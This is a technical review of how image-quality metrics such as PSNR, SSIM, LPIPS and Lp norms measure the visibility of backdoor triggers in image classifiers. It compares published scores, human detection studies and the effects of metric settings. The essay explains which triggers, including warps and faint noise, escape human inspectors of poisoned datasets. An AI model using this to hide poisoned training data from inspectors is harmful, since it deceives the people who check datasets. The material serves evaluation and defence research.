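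Abad and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on the 0.5 threshold. They computed LPIPS for four standard triggers on three datasets. A white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture scores 0.018, less than a twentieth of the limit. A Hello Kitty cartoon blended in at a fifth of full strength scores 0.019. The Input-Aware trigger, which they say introduces perceptible distortions, scores 0.236 on CIFAR-10 and 0.264 on CIFAR-100. Of the 12 combinations, only Input-Aware on Tiny ImageNet exceeds the threshold, at 0.591. Because even the white square passes so easily, passing is weak evidence that any other trigger is hard to see.

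The alternative triggers do much worse on SSIM, scoring between 0.156 and 0.274, whereas the white square scores about 0.94. Abad and colleagues report these values but base their conclusion on LPIPS. Their main argument, that removing a known trigger can leave the backdoor in place, does not depend on that conclusion, and they say they were not trying to make the alternative triggers stealthy.

### Why the same trigger gets different scores

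WaNet was measured both by Abad and colleagues and by Wang, Hasan and colleagues, so it can be used to check whether figures are comparable across papers. Abad and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.935 to 0.950, depending on the dataset, while Wang, Hasan and colleagues report 0.776. LPIPS is 0.007 on CIFAR-10 in the first paper and 0.075 in the second, more than ten times as high. WaNet looks nearly undetectable on the first paper's figures but ranks sixth of eight on the second's.

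Figures can vary considerably even within one paper. Wang, Hasan and colleagues report a PSNR of 36.8 dB for DSBA in their main comparison, but their supplement reports values from 23.2 to 37.1 dB across nine pairings of a training dataset with a test dataset. The lowest value is for the pairing they describe as their default. At 23.2 dB, DSBA would score below both IMPERATIVE and CTRL in the main comparison, although those attacks might also score lower on that pairing.

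Some of this variation comes from the triggers, since the name of an attack does not fix its strength. In the blending attack, the altered image is $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\tau$, where $x$ is the original, $\tau$ is the picture blended into it and $\alpha$ is the blending ratio. It differs from the original by $\alpha(\tau-x)$, so every pixel error is proportional to $\alpha$. Wu and colleagues tested this attack at ratios from 0.01 to 0.4, and over that range the PSNR changes by $20\log_{10}40$, or 32 dB, apart from rounding.

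Figures can also differ when the trigger stays the same, and image size is one of the largest causes. Abad and colleagues put the same 3 × 3 white square on pictures of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels. The larger picture has four times as many pixels, so if the square changes its nine pixels by the same amount, the PSNR improves by 6 dB. The measured LPIPS rose from 0.018 on CIFAR-10 to 0.107 on Tiny ImageNet, while SSIM barely moved, from 0.942 to 0.937. The square on the larger pictures is therefore less visible by PSNR, more visible by LPIPS and about equally visible by SSIM. Different photographs may account for part of the change in LPIPS, but the network matters as well. LPIPS uses five layers of AlexNet and averages over the grid positions in each. The last three layers have nine positions each for a 64 × 64 picture but only one for a 32 × 32 picture, which leaves nothing to average over.

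Papers that use the same dataset may also use different image sizes. Abad and colleagues use Tiny ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, while Wang, Hasan and colleagues list it at 224 × 224. Three attack papers report LPIPS, but only Abad and colleagues name the network they used to compute it, AlexNet.

SSIM scores for small or faint triggers depend heavily on the program's settings, including how it treats the borders of a picture. If the program only uses windows of 11 × 11 pixels that fit entirely inside a picture of 32 × 32, there are 484 window positions, and a 3 × 3 square in the corner overlaps 9 of them, or 1.9%. If the program extends the picture beyond its borders so that every pixel can be the centre of a window, the square overlaps 64 of 1,024 windows, or 6.3%. Without that extension, a square in the middle of the picture would overlap 169 of the 484 windows.

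Another is the range of pixel values, $L$, which sets the constants in the SSIM formula. Suppose the pixels in a smooth patch of sky have a standard deviation of 2 levels, and a trigger adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 4. With the correct range of 255, the SSIM of that patch is 0.81. But some programs store pixels as fractions between 0 and 1, and a researcher can easily use one range for the pixels and the other in the formula. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 but the formula assumes a range of 1, the patch scores 0.33. With the opposite mistake, almost any trigger would score close to 1, and this one scores 0.99999 or higher.

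A mismatch of this kind might explain a puzzle in the alternative-trigger results. In one setting, Abad and colleagues let no pixel change by more than 8 levels out of 255, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, and they report an SSIM of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.895 for a trigger at 30.0 dB, which has at least as much squared error. The two SSIM values need not match, since the pictures and patterns differ, but the gap is large enough to suspect the computation. Neither paper gives the window or the value range it used.

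The method of averaging can change a reported PSNR by several decibels. Suppose one triggered image has an MSE of 1 and another an MSE of 100. Their PSNRs are 48.1 and 28.1 dB, which average to 38.1 dB. Averaging the two MSEs first and then converting to decibels gives 31.1 dB. With the first method, a few nearly untouched images can raise the average enough to obscure a badly altered one. Readers also need to know whether the average covers training or test images, because Tajalli and colleagues found that the two can differ.

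A shared procedure could standardise all of these settings. The ITU has standards for computing PSNR and running viewing tests, but they were written for video and television and don't define when a backdoor trigger becomes invisible. In backdoor research, Wu and colleagues provide a standard protocol for running attacks and defences, with five evaluation metrics that cover accuracy, attack success and the effect of defences, but not visibility. They list image quality separately, among 18 analysis tools.

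## Why can an image-quality score misjudge a trigger?

A shared procedure would make the scores comparable, but they could still fail to match what people see. A trigger that anybody would notice can score well, mostly because the metric averages over the whole picture. Full-reference metrics also count every difference from the original as an error, so a change that looks normal can score badly.

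### Small changes in large pictures

Suppose a trigger changes a square of 3 × 3 pixels by 0.8 of the full range, or 204 levels out of 255, in all three colours, and leaves the other pixels alone. A nearly black square becomes nearly white. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for a picture of $n$ pixels is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\frac{9\times0.8^2}{n}$$

This gives 22.5 dB for a picture of 32 × 32 pixels and 39.4 dB for one of 224 × 224. The square is the same in both, and the extra 16.9 dB comes entirely from untouched pixels. Some of that increase may be justified, because the square looks only a seventh as wide in the larger picture when both are shown at the same width. At full magnification, though, it stands out just as much as before.

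Changing every pixel of the larger picture by about 2.7 levels, a very slight brightening, also gives 39.4 dB, so PSNR can't distinguish this change from the white square. Lin and colleagues describe their trigger, a pattern spread over the whole picture, as "minimally visible" at 28 dB, although its squared error is nearly 14 times that of the white square.

The same thing happens when a metric averages over time. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) used event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of ordinary pictures. Their trigger filled the entire first frame of each recording, yet the PSNR was 40.06 dB and the SSIM was 0.95. They note that a PSNR above 40 dB is normally considered very good, although event data has no fixed maximum value, so this score isn't directly comparable with those for photographs. If the SSIM is a plain average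 over 16 frames, the triggered frame scored only about 0.2.

SSIM averages over windows, so the score depends on the trigger's position as well as its size. The example here uses the common settings: greyscale, 11 × 11 windows with Gaussian weights, and no window extending past the border. Even if every window that the square touches scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the average on a 32 × 32 picture would be 0.981 with the square in a corner (9 of 484 windows) and 0.651 with it in the middle (169 of 484). Papers rarely state these SSIM settings, but *Temporal Persistence for Stylized Rendering* (2026), from computer graphics, does, and it adds that perceived equivalence needs a separate test with people.

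The actual scores are higher because many of the windows that touch the square contain only its edge. On a uniform dark grey picture, the full formula gives 0.998 for the corner square and about 0.79 for the central one, although PSNR is 22.5 dB for both. The corner square scores almost perfectly because pixels near the edge of a window have little weight, and pixels in the corner of the picture are always near the edge of a window. The only window that contains the whole square gives it 0.2% of the total weight. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the central square also scores 0.998.

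### Why norms rank patches and faint patterns differently

An $L_p$ norm adds up the changes instead of averaging them, but it also combines how many pixels change with how much they change, and so trades one off against the other. If $k$ pixels each change by $a$ levels, the norm is $k^{1/p}a$. We can compare the same 3 × 3 square with a faint pattern that changes every pixel by 4 levels, counting a single colour channel. $L_0$ is the number of changed pixels.

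| Norm | Square, either picture size | Faint pattern, 32 × 32 | Faint pattern, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 9 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| $L_1$ | 1,836 | 4,096 | 200,704 |
| $L_2$ | 612 | 128 | 896 |
| $L_\infty$ | 204 | 4 | 4 |

The square is the smaller change by $L_0$ and $L_1$, and the larger one by $L_\infty$. With $L_2$, the answer depends on the size of the picture. In general, if the pattern changes all $n$ pixels by $b$ levels, the order reverses at

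$$p=\frac{\ln(n/k)}{\ln(a/b)}$$

which is about 1.2 for the small picture and 2.2 for the large one. No fact about human vision picks out the right value of $p$. A limit on $L_\infty$ rules out any strong patch, however tiny, whereas a limit on $L_0$ permits a small patch at any contrast.

Different norms can also rank real attacks differently. Liu and colleagues measured FGSM and DeepFool, two attacks that alter images to fool an already trained model. On average, DeepFool's changes had less than half the $L_2$ norm of FGSM's but more than twice the $L_\infty$ norm.

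### Changes that score badly and look normal

Moving a picture sideways by one pixel leaves its content intact, but PSNR then compares each pixel with its former neighbour. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 20 levels (as a root mean square), the shift gives a PSNR of 22.1 dB, slightly worse than the white square on the small picture. In the extreme case of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift swaps the two colours, so the PSNR is 0 dB and the SSIM is close to −1, although both pictures show the same stripes.

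SSIM compares windows, but it has the same problem because it compares each window with the one at the same position in the other image. *Understanding SSIM* finds that, without its small constants, SSIM is qualitatively equivalent to PSNR over the middle of its range for any distortion except a change in brightness.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice such shifts. They showed 30 participants pairs of 256 × 256 patches side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered "same" for 93.3% of the identical pairs, 80.7% of those with a one-pixel shift, 56.0% of those with a two-pixel shift and 10% of those with a nine-pixel shift. So a one-pixel shift is hard to see but not quite invisible, since people reported a difference about 13 percentage points more often than for identical pairs.

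Ghildyal and Liu then tested how the metrics respond to a sideways shift. They took triplets from the LPIPS data, each with an original patch and two distorted versions, and recorded which version each metric scored as closer to the original. They shifted both distorted versions and computed the scores again. The table shows how often each metric's ranking of the two versions changed.

| Metric | 64 pixels wide, shift of 1 | 64 pixels wide, shift of 3 | 256 pixels wide, shift of 1 | 256 pixels wide, shift of 3 |
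|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12.3% | 28.8% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

The metrics are much less stable on small pictures, which is a concern because many backdoor experiments use pictures 32 or 64 pixels wide. However, a one-pixel shift in the shrunken patches corresponds to a four-pixel shift in the larger ones, and only 34.7% of answers were "same" at four pixels. The figures for small pictures therefore include both the metrics' errors and changes that people could see in an enlarged picture.

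*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tests how shifting images affects metrics, using the experiment in which people judged whether two 64 × 64 patches were the same. A two-pixel shift lowered the score by 18 points for MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that also compares shrunken copies of the images. The same shift lowered the scores of two versions of LPIPS by about 3 and 7 points.

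One possible remedy is to align the two images before comparing them. The PASS score that Li, Xue and colleagues used in 2019 fits one geometric transformation to the whole picture and then computes SSIM. This can undo a shift, a rotation or a change of viewpoint, but not a warp like WaNet's, which moves different parts of the picture by different amounts. Each part stays slightly shifted after alignment, and the error is largest along sharp edges.

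Colour and brightness changes cause another kind of disagreement. Making every pixel 25 levels brighter gives a PSNR of 20.2 dB, worse than either of the two white squares. In an area with average brightness of 100, SSIM stays at 0.98 because it is designed to score such changes highly. *Extended object reconstruction in adaptive-optics imaging* (2012), a paper on sharpening astronomical pictures, treats this as a weakness of SSIM and recommends using SSIM and squared error as complements.

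The gap can be far wider if a program converts the pictures to greyscale first. With the standard weights for high-definition television, brightness is 0.2126 times the red value plus 0.7152 times the green and 0.0722 times the blue. Adding 100 levels of red and removing 30 of green therefore changes the brightness by about a fifth of a level. This would turn a grey wall pink, but the SSIM of the greyscale pictures would still round to 1.00, while the PSNR computed on the colours would be 12.5 dB.

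Most people notice a colour filter when the filtered picture is beside the original, but accept the picture when they see it alone, as with the Instagram filter in Liu and colleagues' study. The filter's low PSNR fits the first situation but not the second, so it is not a mistake in the same sense as the low PSNR of a one-pixel shift. Any score that gives a single value for the two images cannot be right about both situations.

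### The background and the viewer

Faint noise that stands out against a clear sky may be impossible to find in gravel, because the texture hides it. Vision scientists call this masking. PSNR doesn't account for masking, so noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels gives 36.1 dB on any background. SSIM partly accounts for it, because its formula includes each window's contrast. The same noise scores 0.81 on the smooth sky of the earlier example and 0.99 on gravel with a standard deviation of 30.

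*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 metrics with human vision, using tests that vision scientists normally give to people. The researchers gave each metric a plain field and the same field with a small patch of stripes added, and varied the stripes' contrast and width. For the masking tests, both images also contained stronger stripes or random noise. A metric received a higher alignment score if its output rose more closely in step with the stripes' contrast, measured in multiples of the contrast at which people can just detect them.

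| Metric | Stripes on a plain field | Stripes masked by stripes | Stripes masked by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.535 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |

SSIM does worst on the plain field because it responds most strongly to the finest stripes, whereas people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. PSNR responds to all widths equally. LPIPS predicts masking well but does worse than PSNR on the plain field, so it may be more reliable for a trigger in foliage than for one in a clear sky. These results may not hold for particular attacks, since the test patterns were stripes, not stickers or warps.

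Backdoor researchers have seen the effect of the background too. In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), which used event-camera data, 25 participants tried to pick the one altered image out of four. They failed when the trigger patch was in the part of the picture with the most activity. A patch was easier to see in a part with little activity and in a colour uncommon there. The paper also compares a square patch with a trigger generated separately for each input. The two have similar SSIM scores, but the square is clearly visible in the middle of the picture, while the image with the generated trigger is indistinguishable from the clean one.

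Viewing distance changes which patterns people can detect. Human vision is most sensitive to stripes that repeat 2 to 4 times per degree of the visual field. Hammou and colleagues assumed about 60 pixels per degree, in line with the ITU's viewing distance for television. At that resolution, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels appear 7.5 times per degree, which is above the most sensitive range. If the viewer halves the distance or doubles the size of the picture, the stripes appear 3.75 times per degree, which is within that range, but PSNR and SSIM stay the same. Hammou and colleagues had to assume a resolution and a screen brightness because most of the metrics don't take either as an input.

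At 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, a 32 × 32 image looks about as wide as the full moon. Anyone inspecting it would enlarge it, and what they saw would depend partly on how much they enlarged it.

Instructions also affect whether people notice a change. In a pilot study, Ghildyal and Liu asked people whether two pictures looked the same. Many were unsure whether the question was about the objects, the image quality or something else, and they tended to miss the shifts. In the main study, the researchers told participants that one image might be shifted, which they acknowledge probably made people more sensitive to shifts. The images were of the same kind in both studies, so a metric computed only from the two images cannot reflect the effect of the instructions.

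### Scoring the worst window

A natural way to fix the averaging problem is to score small regions separately and report the worst score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, did this after noticing that a BadNets trigger had high PSNR and SSIM despite being obvious. The trigger was a 21 × 21 pixel white square in the corner of each frame, covering about 0.9% of the frame. They divided the frames into 28 × 28 pixel windows and computed both scores in each one. They compared the square with WaNet, with their own attack, which spreads small changes across the frames of a video, and with FTtrojan, which alters selected frequencies in each frame.

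| Trigger | Average SSIM | Lowest SSIM | Average PSNR (dB) | Lowest PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 0.987 | 0.173 | 97.2 | 36.3 |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.842 | 38.8 | 34.3 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues' own | 0.983 | 0.972 | 42.9 | 41.6 |
| FTtrojan | 0.991 | 0.982 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

The white square is less visible than two of the other three triggers by average SSIM, but by far the most visible of the four by lowest SSIM. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested the blending attack and SIG, whose lowest SSIM values are 0.435 and 0.515, but which attack has which value differs between two of the paper's tables.

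The square's lowest PSNR, 36.3 dB, is still better than WaNet's, which seems to count against the repair, but that value is hard to believe. The square fills 56% of a window, so 36.3 dB would mean that it changed its pixels by only about 5 levels (as a root mean square). Turning a mid-grey corner white would give about 9 dB and put the square last, as it should be. The average of 97.2 dB also means little. An untouched window has an infinite PSNR, so the program must have substituted a finite number, apparently about 98 dB, and the average mostly reflects that number. The SSIM results are therefore much better evidence for the repair than the PSNR ones.

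The scores also depend on where the windows fall. Li, Wang and colleagues call them sliding windows, but their SSIM average exactly matches that of 64 non-overlapping windows, 63 scoring 1 and one scoring 0.173. The whole square happened to fit in a single window. If it had been centred on a point where four windows meet, each would have contained about a quarter of it, and the lowest PSNR would have been roughly 6 dB higher. Overlapping windows reduce this dependence but take more computation.

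Someone also has to choose the window size. *Mask and Restore* (2023), a defence that compares a suspect picture with a network's reconstruction of it, notes that larger windows generally give less extreme SSIM values because they average over more pixels. With PSNR, a single-pixel window makes the lowest score depend only on the largest change, as $L_\infty$ does, while a window covering the whole picture gives ordinary PSNR. A 28 × 28 window suits a 21 × 21 square on a 224 × 224 picture, but it would cover most of a 32 × 32 picture.

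Even with well-chosen windows, taking the lowest score corrects only the averaging. It makes the problem with shifts and warps worse, because the lowest score will come from the window with the sharpest edges, where a tiny movement causes the largest error. Li, Wang and colleagues describe WaNet, which warps images, as relatively obvious to the eye, but they base this on the scores and example pictures, without a test on observers. Taking the lowest score makes no difference for a uniform brightening of 25 levels, which gives 20.2 dB in every window as long as no pixel reaches the maximum. If somebody adds glasses to a face, the window over the eyes will have a very low score. That correctly locates the change, but a person who has never seen the original photograph would just see someone wearing glasses.

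## Do the scores agree with what people notice?

A metric that fails on colour filters or one-pixel shifts could still be useful if it ranks most triggers as people would. *Hide and Seek* is the most extensive test of whether the usual scores do this. Liu and colleagues scored 20 attacks with 24 metrics, then asked people to look for the alterations. The scores matched people's answers fairly well when people could compare each image with its original, but much less well when they could not.

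Ten of the 20 attacks are backdoor attacks, and the other ten are evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Some backdoor attacks come in more than one version, so the study covers 23 settings. Liu and colleagues applied each one to 1,000 images from each of six datasets: ImageNet, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, and three collections of digits on coloured backgrounds.

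### Three questionnaires

The study had a separate questionnaire for each of its three kinds of inspector. Each contained 20 questions.

- With the original: participants saw a clean image beside a second version and said whether the two looked identical. In a tenth of the pairs they were identical.
- With clean examples: participants saw three clean images from a dataset, then judged whether each of 20 other images from that dataset was benign or suspicious.
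- With no reference: participants did the same without the three examples.

Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images to four times their original size and shrank the ImageNet pictures to 200 × 200 pixels.

Liu and colleagues chose senior undergraduate and graduate computer science students from their own three institutions as participants, because such students resemble the system administrators and machine-learning users who might inspect images in practice. In six weeks the students returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 answers, split almost evenly among the three conditions. They worked fast, with a median time of 91 seconds for 20 pairs that included the original and 66 seconds for 20 single images shown with clean examples.

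Liu and colleagues originally planned to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a trial, they paid for 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. The workers reported a difference in about half of the identical pairs and about half of the pairs that showed two completely different pictures. Liu and colleagues concluded that the answers were almost random and gave up on the platform.

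### What people noticed

The detection rate is the share of altered images that participants flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that they flagged.

| | With the original | With clean examples | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, mean detection rate | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram filter | 98.6% | 33% to 39% | 33% to 39% |
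| WaNet | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

When participants had the original for comparison, they noticed the changes more than 70% of the time in 17 of the 23 settings, and more than 85% of the time in 11 of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacks' inventors, who mostly claim or assume that people will not notice the changes, are wrong in most cases.

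Patches were the easiest to find. Their mean detection rate was 92.7% when people saw the original and 89.0% when they saw clean examples, so seeing the original hardly helped. A small patch was harder to find on ImageNet, where it takes up less of the picture.

Faint noise was harder to find, but how often participants noticed it depended on the type of attack. They flagged noise from evasion attacks 62.0% of the time when shown the original image and 49.4% when shown clean examples. For noise from backdoor attacks, the rates were between 70% and 80%. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor attacker needs the model to learn the noise as a feature, which takes a stronger pattern than fooling a finished model does. This also affects clean-label poisoning. One attack they tested, HiddenTrigger, avoids suspicious labels by keeping the labels of its poisoned images correct, but the images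 themselves look more suspicious, with a PSNR of only 27.4 dB, the lowest of any noise attack in the study.

Detection of transformations depended most on what participants could compare the images with. The mean detection rate was 72.9% with the original, about 50% with clean examples, and 53.7% with no reference. The Instagram filter accounts for some of this fall. Its PSNR of 12.6 dB is the lowest of all the attacks and 21 dB below WaNet's, yet without the original, participants flagged it about as often as they flagged WaNet with no reference.

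People's answers also varied by dataset. Participants easily found most attacks on the synthetic digits, which have clean backgrounds, but noise was harder to see in ImageNet's busier photographs. Liu and colleagues report, however, that each attack's metric scores followed a very similar pattern on all six datasets, and that the dataset was not a significant factor in those scores.

### Do people detect more without a reference?

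The mean detection rate rose from 62.2% when inspectors had clean examples to 67.9% when they had no reference. Liu and colleagues say this refutes the common belief that altered images are likely to escape novices who don't know the dataset. But false alarms nearly doubled, from 12.5% to 23.7%, and a detection rate can rise simply because people flag more images, whether or not they are altered.

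Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say "suspicious". It assumes that each image gives the observer some impression of oddness, and that the observer flags the image if the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Clean and altered images produce two overlapping bell curves of impressions. Lowering the threshold raises both detections and false alarms, but leaves the curves where they are. The sensitivity index $d'$ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

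$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. An observer who cannot tell the images apart has a $d'$ of 0.

Liu and colleagues do not report $d'$. The values below are a calculation from their pooled rates:

| Condition | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ |
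|---|---|---|---|
| With the original | 0.70 | −1.62 | 2.3 |
| With clean examples | 0.31 | −1.15 | 1.5 |
| With no reference | 0.46 | −0.72 | 1.2 |

People with no reference did worst on this measure. They found more altered images because they were more willing to flag any image. With a $d'$ of 1.46, participants with clean examples would be expected to catch 77% of the altered images, instead of 62%, if they had accepted a false-alarm rate of 23.7%.

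The difference matters in a large dataset, such as the one Chen and colleagues imagined, with about 50 poisoned images among 600,000. At the rates in this study, inspectors with clean examples would find 31 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 75,000 clean images, while inspectors without them would find 34 and wrongly flag about 142,000.

The calculation pools people whose thresholds differ, which usually makes $d'$ too small, and not necessarily by the same amount in each condition. It also assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. Comparing two images calls for a different formula from judging a single image, so the 2.3 is not strictly on the same scale as the other two values. However, subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate, which doesn't rely on the bell curves, gives the same ordering, with differences of 71, 50 and 44 percentage points.

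A more serious limit is that the false alarms came largely from particular datasets. MNIST-M, which combines handwritten digits with patches of photographs, looks strange even when unaltered. Participants flagged 30.3% of its clean images when they were given clean examples and 48.8% when they were not. For ImageNet, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three conditions. Clean examples therefore help most when a dataset's normal images look odd, and the pooled figures do not show whether they help with ordinary photographs.

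False alarms also affect how well hidden the best triggers appear. With no reference, participants flagged 32.6% of WaNet's warped images, but they also flagged 23.7% of clean images. When they had clean examples, the rates were 17.8% and 12.5%. Participants could barely tell warped images from clean ones in either case. They could when they had the original to compare, flagging 28.5% of the warped images and only 5.2% of the identical pairs.

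### How well the scores rank the attacks

To compare metrics with people, Liu and colleagues used rank correlation, which considers only the order of the attacks. If $n$ attacks have no tied values, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s two ranks. Five attacks from the extremes of the study show how it works. The watermark is a patch attack like the square, and CW is an evasion attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool a model. The detection rates are those with the original.

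| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Detection rate | Rank by PSNR | Rank by detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 44.3 | 23.3% | 1 | 1 |
| WaNet | 33.6 | 28.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Instagram filter | 12.6 | 98.6% | 5 | 3 |
| Watermark | 17.4 | 98.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Square | 19.0 | 98.9% | 3 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho=1-48/120=0.6$. By convention this would be written as −0.6, because a high PSNR goes with a low detection rate. A drawback of $\rho$ is that tiny differences in detection rate can weaken it. PSNR separates the two hard attacks from the three easy ones perfectly, and the correlation is imperfect only because of the order of 98.6%, 98.7% and 98.9%, which is probably due to chance.

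The correlations below are across all the attacks. SAM, the spectral angle mapper, comes from remote sensing and measures the difference in colour between two pixels as an angle. $L_0$ here is the share of changed pixels, not their number.

| Metric | With the original | With clean examples | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
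| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| $L_0$ | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 |

PSNR does as well as any of the 24 metrics when people can see the original, despite its flaws as a model of vision, but it does worse than LPIPS when they can't. Liu and colleagues also report Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. If there are no ties, a metric puts a share $(1+|\tau|)/2$ of all pairs of attacks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. With the original, that share is about 84% for PSNR and 82% for LPIPS. Without it, the shares are about 70% and 73%.

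These differences between metrics are small compared with the uncertainty. If each of the 23 settings counts as one point, a correlation of −0.48 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to −0.75, so the data cannot show that LPIPS is better than SSIM for an inspector with no reference. The drop from the first condition to the others is more convincing because it occurs for all the main metrics, as expected of full-reference scores.

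Agreement was much stronger among attacks that spread faint noise over the whole picture:

| Metric | Noise attacks, with clean examples | Noise attacks, with no reference |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $L_0$ | 0.74 | 0.60 |

This is probably because noise attacks differ mainly in strength, so any sensible measure of strength will rank them. $L_\infty$ is the exception because most of these attacks have the same limit of 8 levels per pixel, which gives them nearly the same $L_\infty$ value. The correlation between $L_0$ and detection changes sign. Among noise attacks, changing more pixels makes detection more likely, but across all attacks it goes with slightly less detection, because patches change the fewest pixels and are the easiest to see.

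Liu and colleagues say only that the correlations were weak for patches and for transformations, without giving figures. The two results may have different causes. Participants found nearly all the patches, which leaves little variation for a metric to predict, and there were only five patch settings. People's answers about the transformations varied a great deal, but a metric can predict them wrongly, as the filter shows.

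### Earlier studies of evasion attacks

Before *Hide and Seek*, researchers had tested metrics against human perception, but only on evasion attacks. Their results seem contradictory because the alterations varied so much.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, found very close agreement between metric scores and people's ratings. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. In a laboratory that followed the ITU's rules for television tests, 18 people saw each image beside its original and rated the damage on the five-grade impairment scale. The absolute rank correlation between ratings and scores was 0.958 for PSNR and 0.939 for SSIM. It was highest for MAD (most apparent distortion), at 0.973, and lowest for $L_\infty$, at 0.645.

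All six attacks produce the same kind of noise, and the researchers chose settings that covered the whole range from imperceptible to very annoying. For one attack, the strongest setting was 200 times the weakest. Ranking such images is much easier than ranking a faint warp against a small sticker. Fezza and colleagues conclude that $L_p$ norms are unsuitable for measuring visibility and that full-reference metrics should replace them. Their data support this for $L_\infty$, but $L_2$ has the same rank correlation as PSNR, 0.958, which is always the case for images of equal size.

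*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested a wider mixture of attacks, including warps, colour changes, JPEG-like artefacts and noise. It reused the just-noticeable-difference test from the original LPIPS paper and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. An attack's mean LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network correlated better than $L_2$ did.

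This is LPIPS's best result in any of these studies, and it covers changes that resemble some backdoor triggers. But it concerns averages for whole attacks at fixed strengths, not single images, and none of the alterations was a patch. Laidlaw and colleagues treat patches as a separate problem because people can plainly see them. Their workers, like those of Liu and colleagues, came from Mechanical Turk, but they reported a difference in only 4.1% of identical pairs, so the platform does not always produce the near-random answers that Liu and colleagues received.

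Sen, Zhu and colleagues compared changes of different shapes in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it. The changes included noise from two evasion attacks, rectangles of different sizes, scattered dots, and a shift of every pixel value towards mid-grey. The researchers recruited 68 workers and kept the 42 who responded correctly to four obvious changes.

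The images that people had marked as just noticeable got different scores, whereas a metric that measured visibility would have scored them all the same. On the macaw, the median $L_2$ norm was 1,049 for one type of noise and 4,402 for the shift towards grey, which correspond to PSNRs of about 42 dB and 30 dB. On the cat, people first noticed a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels when it had changed by 35 levels, and a rectangle of 101 × 101 pixels when it had changed by 12.

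Sen and colleagues made a comparison that rules out every $L_p$ norm as a measure of visibility. They changed 288 red values on the cat, either scattered at random or grouped around its eyes. If each value changes by $a$ levels, the norm is $288^{1/p}a$ in both cases, so for any $p$ the two changes should become visible at the same $a$. The median $a$ at which people noticed the change was 62 levels for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes. People look at eyes, but an $L_p$ norm doesn't depend on where in the image the changes are.

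SSIM failed the same test, and so did distances between the features of a neural network. The network result is weak evidence about LPIPS, because Sen and colleagues took the features from the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network they had designed their two kinds of noise to fool. Noise designed to disturb a network will naturally change its features a lot. Of all the measures they tried, the $L_3$ norm came closest to giving constant values, but it still varied a good deal.

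Sen and colleagues built on a 2018 study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. As Sen and colleagues describe it, participants in that study looked at altered thumbnails from two standard datasets and said what they saw. People could give different answers for images at the same distance from the original by $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$. Sen and colleagues argue that the study did not test visibility, because someone may notice a change long before it stops them recognising the object.

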